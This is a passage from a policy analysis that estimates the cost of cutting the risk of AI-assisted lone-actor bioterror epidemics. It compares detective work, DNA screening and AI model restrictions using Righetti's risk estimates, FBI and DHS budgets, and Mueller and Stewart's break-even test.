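Righetti is least sure how many people would attempt an attack. The record of biological plots suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. Attempts to assassinate American presidents, which he used as a rough comparison, suggested about 0.1 per million people. Some experts he surveyed gave figures as high as 100 per million, but he suspects they misread the question.

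The public record may also miss most attempts. Several specialists told Righetti that people in the United States try to use ricin more than ten times a year, over 30 times the rate in published cases. If attempts with viruses were undercounted as much, about 0.3 per million science graduates would try each year, ten times the rate he uses for a world without AI. Police and intelligence services hold the unpublished cases, so paying analysts to count them might be one of the cheapest useful things a government could do.

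Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their middle estimates were a little lower, at 0.1 per cent a year without AI and 0.6 per cent with it, or 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths a year. Estimates with AI ranged from 550 deaths a year to 250,000. The six experts alone estimated 5,000 deaths without AI and 7,000 with it, an increase of only 2,000.

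The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. He accepts this as a drawback of giving them detailed information. A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose respondents had not seen his numbers, also found a roughly sevenfold rise, from about 0.3 to 2 per cent, but for all human-caused epidemics, including laboratory accidents.

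A survey can't include an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for judging future risks only by past ones, and recommends that teams write detailed scenarios for insurers to price. American insurers already do something similar under terrorism-insurance law, which has required them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological car bomb in Atlanta.

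Uncertainty about how many people will attempt attacks matters less for comparing measures than for deciding how much to spend in total. If ten times as many people try as Righetti thinks, a good filter and a good detective squad each prevent ten times as many deaths, so their ranking stays the same.

### The price of a halving

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, so a government needs to know which it can halve most cheaply.

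Few measures achieve exactly one halving, but their prices can still go on a common scale:

cost per halving = yearly cost ÷ log₂(risk before ÷ risk after)

Suppose, with invented figures, that undercover work costs $200 million a year and cuts the risk by 29 per cent. Two successive cuts of that size would roughly halve the risk, so the work costs about $400 million per halving. A screening rule that costs $50 million and cuts the risk by 10 per cent achieves about 0.15 of a halving, so it costs about $330 million per halving. The rule is better value, though it prevents fewer deaths.

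Each halving prevents half as many deaths as the one before. Starting from 14,000 deaths a year, the first saves 7,000 lives a year, the second 3,500 and the third 1,750. Each halving also usually costs more than the last, because governments and companies do the easy things first. The sevenfold rise that Righetti expects from strong AI is about 2.8 doublings, so three halvings would slightly more than undo it.

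Righetti's figures give a rough idea of how many times a model restriction could halve the risk of an epidemic. If the restriction denied AI help to everyone except PhDs, who kept it through trusted access, the yearly chance of an epidemic would fall from 1.1 per cent to about 0.27 per cent, or two halvings. But if half of the people denied access found equally good help elsewhere, for instance from an open-weight model, the chance would fall only to about 0.7 per cent, which is less than one halving. The restriction would then cost roughly three times as much per halving, even though the developer had spent no more.

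Delaying attackers may be a cheaper way to halve the number of attacks. Righetti studied how long people persist with hard projects, using past terrorist plots and, as a check, research on dieters, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in a month, about a third would last three months and 8 per cent a year. So a refusal, a slow DNA order or a wrong answer that doubles the length of a plot could roughly halve the number of people who finish it, even if nobody catches them.

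Measures aimed at intent become more valuable if AI also makes people more willing to try, since someone who would never have attempted a hopeless project may attempt one that a chatbot makes look feasible. Righetti tested this for the science graduates. Raising their laboratory success rate to 10 per cent alone left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one in a million alone left them below 33,000. Doing both took them above 100,000. Dissuading people is therefore worth more when the models are more capable.

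### How much better detection would have to get

Police work mainly affects the third factor, the share of capable people who get past practical obstacles. Righetti's summary table labels this factor as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter where he estimates it defines it as the share who succeed. The chapter's definition better fits his total of 89,000 people who could make a virus today, because his figures multiply to about 98,000 under that definition and about 230,000 under the table's. His estimates therefore imply that society now stops about 35 per cent of the capable PhDs and 74 per cent of the other capable people.

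To cancel a sevenfold rise through this factor alone, society would have to cut the share who get through to a seventh of its present level. For PhDs, that share would fall from 65 per cent to about 9, which means stopping 91 per cent of them. For everyone else, it would fall from 26 per cent to about 4, which means stopping 96 per cent. Righetti is inconsistent about the present share for people without PhDs, giving 33 per cent in one table and 50 per cent in his text, but every one of these figures would require stopping more than 90 per cent.

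The police account for only part of the present figure, because it also covers DNA screening, setting up a working laboratory and releasing the agent. As a check, Righetti supposes that each of these three obstacles stops 30 per cent of attackers and that detection stops another 30 per cent, so 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, get past all four. To cancel the AI effect on its own, detection would have to stop 90 per cent of attackers instead of 30 (0.7 ÷ 7 = 0.1). If all four obstacles became harder together, each would have to stop only 57 per cent. Spreading the effort looks much more achievable, though the police would do only part of the work.

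Detection would not have to be as effective under the experts' estimates. Their middle estimate of the yearly risk triples, from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, so society would have to stop 78 per cent of capable people with PhDs and 91 per cent of those without to cancel the rise. In Righetti's worst case, where AI could also identify more dangerous viruses, he expects 52,000 deaths a year, 26 times the baseline. Stopping 99 per cent of capable people without PhDs would only just cancel that rise.

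Nothing in the public record suggests that detectives could stop nine in ten attackers of this kind, because no known tip or sting exposed any of the best-known sophisticated biological plots.

A national police force also covers only some of the world's potential attackers. Righetti scales up American figures to the world by multiplying the number of PhDs by 3.5 and the number of other people by four, which puts a little over a quarter of potential attackers in the United States. If American police halved the number who get past them at home, the worldwide risk would fall by about 13 per cent, and Americans would still face epidemics that began abroad. An American AI company's restriction applies to its users in every country, so it might halve the risk more times for the same money, as long as rival models are worse or equally well guarded.

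### What governments and companies spend now

The FBI's budget shows what a large actor-focused effort costs. Congress gave the bureau $10.6 billion for 2026, according to the FBI's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*. The detailed request (FBI, 2026) assigns $4.19 billion of this to counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and the FBI requests $5.03 billion for the same work in 2027. Besides counterterrorism, these sums cover spy-catching, part of the bureau's work on hacking, and a share of its hostage-rescue and bomb-disposal teams. The weapons-of-mass-destruction programme is part of the counterterrorism division, and the request gives no separate figure for it.

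The 2027 total includes an extra $166 million for counterterrorism, which the FBI wants to spend on AI tools, computer systems for the intelligence agencies, preparations for the 2028 Olympics, and carrying out a presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism. International Business Times UK's *Trump Asks Congress For Massive Counterterrorism Budget Targeting 'Anti-Americanism' And Ideological Dissent* describes a new centre, set up under that memorandum, to identify Americans whom the government considers domestic terrorists. The Olympic work includes making dangerous devices safe, but none of these purposes is mainly about finding people who want chemical or biological weapons. Even if more detectives are needed to stop such people, a larger counterterrorism budget would not necessarily provide them.

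In the 2026 spending act, Congress dismantled the homeland security department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction and moved its programmes, worth about $374 million, to other parts of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). These include $84 million for a biological support programme, $57 million mainly for planning detection systems and tracking outbreaks, and $36 million for large scanners. Most of the money pays for detection, training and research rather than finding attackers or restricting AI models.

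Filters like Anthropic's look cheap beside these sums. A company that spends $1 billion a year on computing would spend roughly $10 million a year on computing for the filters. That figure excludes the salaries of the people who build and test the filters and review flagged accounts. The largest drawback, which no budget records, is that the filters keep honest scientists from doing some of their work.

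Congress can move money between the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, but it would have to change two bills because Homeland Security has its own spending bill. If a developer spent less on its filters, however, the company would keep the savings.

But governments can make an industry pay for public security. Air passengers pay a fee towards airport screening, and the Congressional Research Service expects it to contribute $4.65 billion in 2027 if Congress approves the administration's plan. A levy on AI companies could pay for detectives or DNA screening in the same way.

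A government can also order a developer to restrict a model at almost no expense to the taxpayer, since the company and its users bear the cost. This makes restrictions look cheap to a finance ministry even when they are expensive for the country. Detectives look expensive because nearly all of their cost appears in a public budget. A fair comparison would count the costs to companies and users as well as those to the government.

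### The break-even test

Political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart argue that security agencies tend to identify a danger and try to do something about it without asking whether the measure is worth its price. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, propose a test with four variables: the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that a measure removes, and the measure's cost. Since the likelihood is usually unknown, they work out how high it would have to be:

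attacks needed each year = yearly cost ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

They estimated the losses at $100 million for the 2009 Fort Hood shooting, $500 million for the Boston Marathon bombing and $200 billion for September 11. The FBI was then spending about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If that work removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would break even by preventing six or seven attacks the size of Boston's every year, or one like September 11 every 60 years. At today's spending of $4.19 billion, without adjusting their loss estimates for inflation, it would have to prevent about nine Boston-sized attacks a year, or one like September 11 every 43 years.

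Mueller and Stewart think some readers would find one September 11 every 60 years plausible. They are much more critical of the $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic counterterrorism spending since 2001. Even if the increase halved the risk, it would have had to prevent 150 attacks like the Boston bombing every year to be justified.

The Cato Institute did a similar calculation and found that, to break even, all American counterterrorism spending would have had to save 11,796 lives a year since September 11. Attackers murdered 172 people on American soil from 2002 to 2017. Righetti's AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If he is right, and if the spending could prevent those deaths, the threat could justify a budget that ordinary terrorism does not, though most of the deaths would be outside the United States.

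These tests apply to whole budgets, but the next dollar usually achieves less than the average one. Mueller and Stewart cite a study of shopping centres in which the cheapest measure, reporting suspicious packages, cut the risk by 60 per cent, while costly bag searches at the doors cut it by 15 per cent. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's whole counterterrorism effort, but Mueller and Stewart think they barely reduce the risk. They would rather spend on the FBI because it deals with every kind of terrorist threat and can quickly switch to a new one.

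A government that wants more detectives might therefore take the money from airport security, without cutting anything that protects AI models. A paper from the Cato Institute argues more generally that a government must justify its spending if the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

### Guns, poisons and contagious agents

New spending can only prevent harm that current defences don't already prevent. The table values that harm at $8.75 million per life, the US government figure that Righetti uses. The first two rows are averages from the historical record, and the others are his estimates.

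| | Deaths a year | Value of preventing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism on US soil, 2002 to 2017 | 11 | $94 million |
| CBRN attacks worldwide, 1990 to 2024 | 16 | $137 million |
| Lone-actor epidemics worldwide, without strong AI help | 2,000 | $17.5 billion |
| Lone-actor epidemics worldwide, with strong AI help | 14,000 | $122 billion |

**Conventional attacks.** Even if an extra $100 million a year for American detectives had prevented all 11 of those deaths, the value of the lives saved would have fallen slightly short of the cost. Counting indirect losses strengthens the case. The Boston bombing killed three people but cost around $500 million, much of it in lost business and travel, so preventing one such attack every five years would cover the spending.

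Restricting models does less good for the money. If refusals prevented one in ten of the 11 deaths, the benefit would be about $9 million a year, less than one large developer spends on computing for its filters. Refusing to help plan a shooting is still worth doing where it costs almost nothing, but money meant to stop gun and bomb attacks should go to finding would-be attackers.

**Chemical weapons.** The 16 deaths a year are mostly from chemical attacks, and preventing all of them would be worth $137 million a year in lives saved. That would pay for cheap measures such as licences and sellers' reports, but not for a large new programme of detective work or filtering. Including injuries and panic would raise the figure. By Mueller and Stewart's count, deaths made up only a tenth of the total loss from September 11, and applying the same ratio here would give about $1.4 billion a year.

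A rare attack far worse than any on record would change the calculation. If an attack killed 1,000 people, the lives lost would be valued at $8.75 billion, so spending $100 million a year would break even by preventing one such attack every 87 years. The choice between detectives and filters is close here. A developer that already runs a biology filter can extend it to the worst chemical agents with little extra computing, and the main burden would fall on honest chemists. Detectives have a better record against chemical plots than against biological ones, and they also catch plotters who would otherwise switch to bombs.

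For contagious agents, spending $100 million a year breaks even if it cuts Righetti's baseline risk by about 0.6 per cent, or the risk with strong AI by less than 0.1 per cent. Even at the bottom of his baseline range, 146 deaths a year, the spending would need to cut risk by 8 per cent. Counting only American lives, about 4 per cent of the world's total, would raise the 0.6 per cent figure to 14 per cent.

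Almost any measure that works at all would pass this test, so it doesn't help in choosing between detectives and filters. It also doesn't help identify waste, because nobody could measure a 0.6 per cent cut in so small a risk. The cost per halving is a better guide, and for contagious agents it favours measures that don't depend on recognising the attacker in advance. Restrictions on the best models could provide up to two halvings while open-weight models lag behind. DNA screening works whichever model the attacker used, and screening one more order costs much less than having detectives check one more suspect. Detectives remain the main protection against the PhDs whom trusted access would let through. By Righetti's figures, these PhDs would have a 0.23 per cent yearly chance of starting an epidemic with strong AI help, which is higher than the chance for all lone actors without that help.

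Finding attackers does not change Righetti's last two factors, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does. Restricting models changes them only if AI could otherwise help attackers identify more dangerous viruses. Vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and prepared hospitals reduce both, however the outbreak started. Righetti gave his reviewers a figure of about 1 per cent for the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, with 30 million deaths, which implies 300,000 expected deaths a year. Halving the deaths in any pandemic would therefore save about 150,000 lives a year from pandemics on that scale, and another 7,000 from attacks by lone actors with strong AI help. A measure that did this could cost about 20 times as much as one that halved only the deaths from those attacks and still save as many lives for the money.
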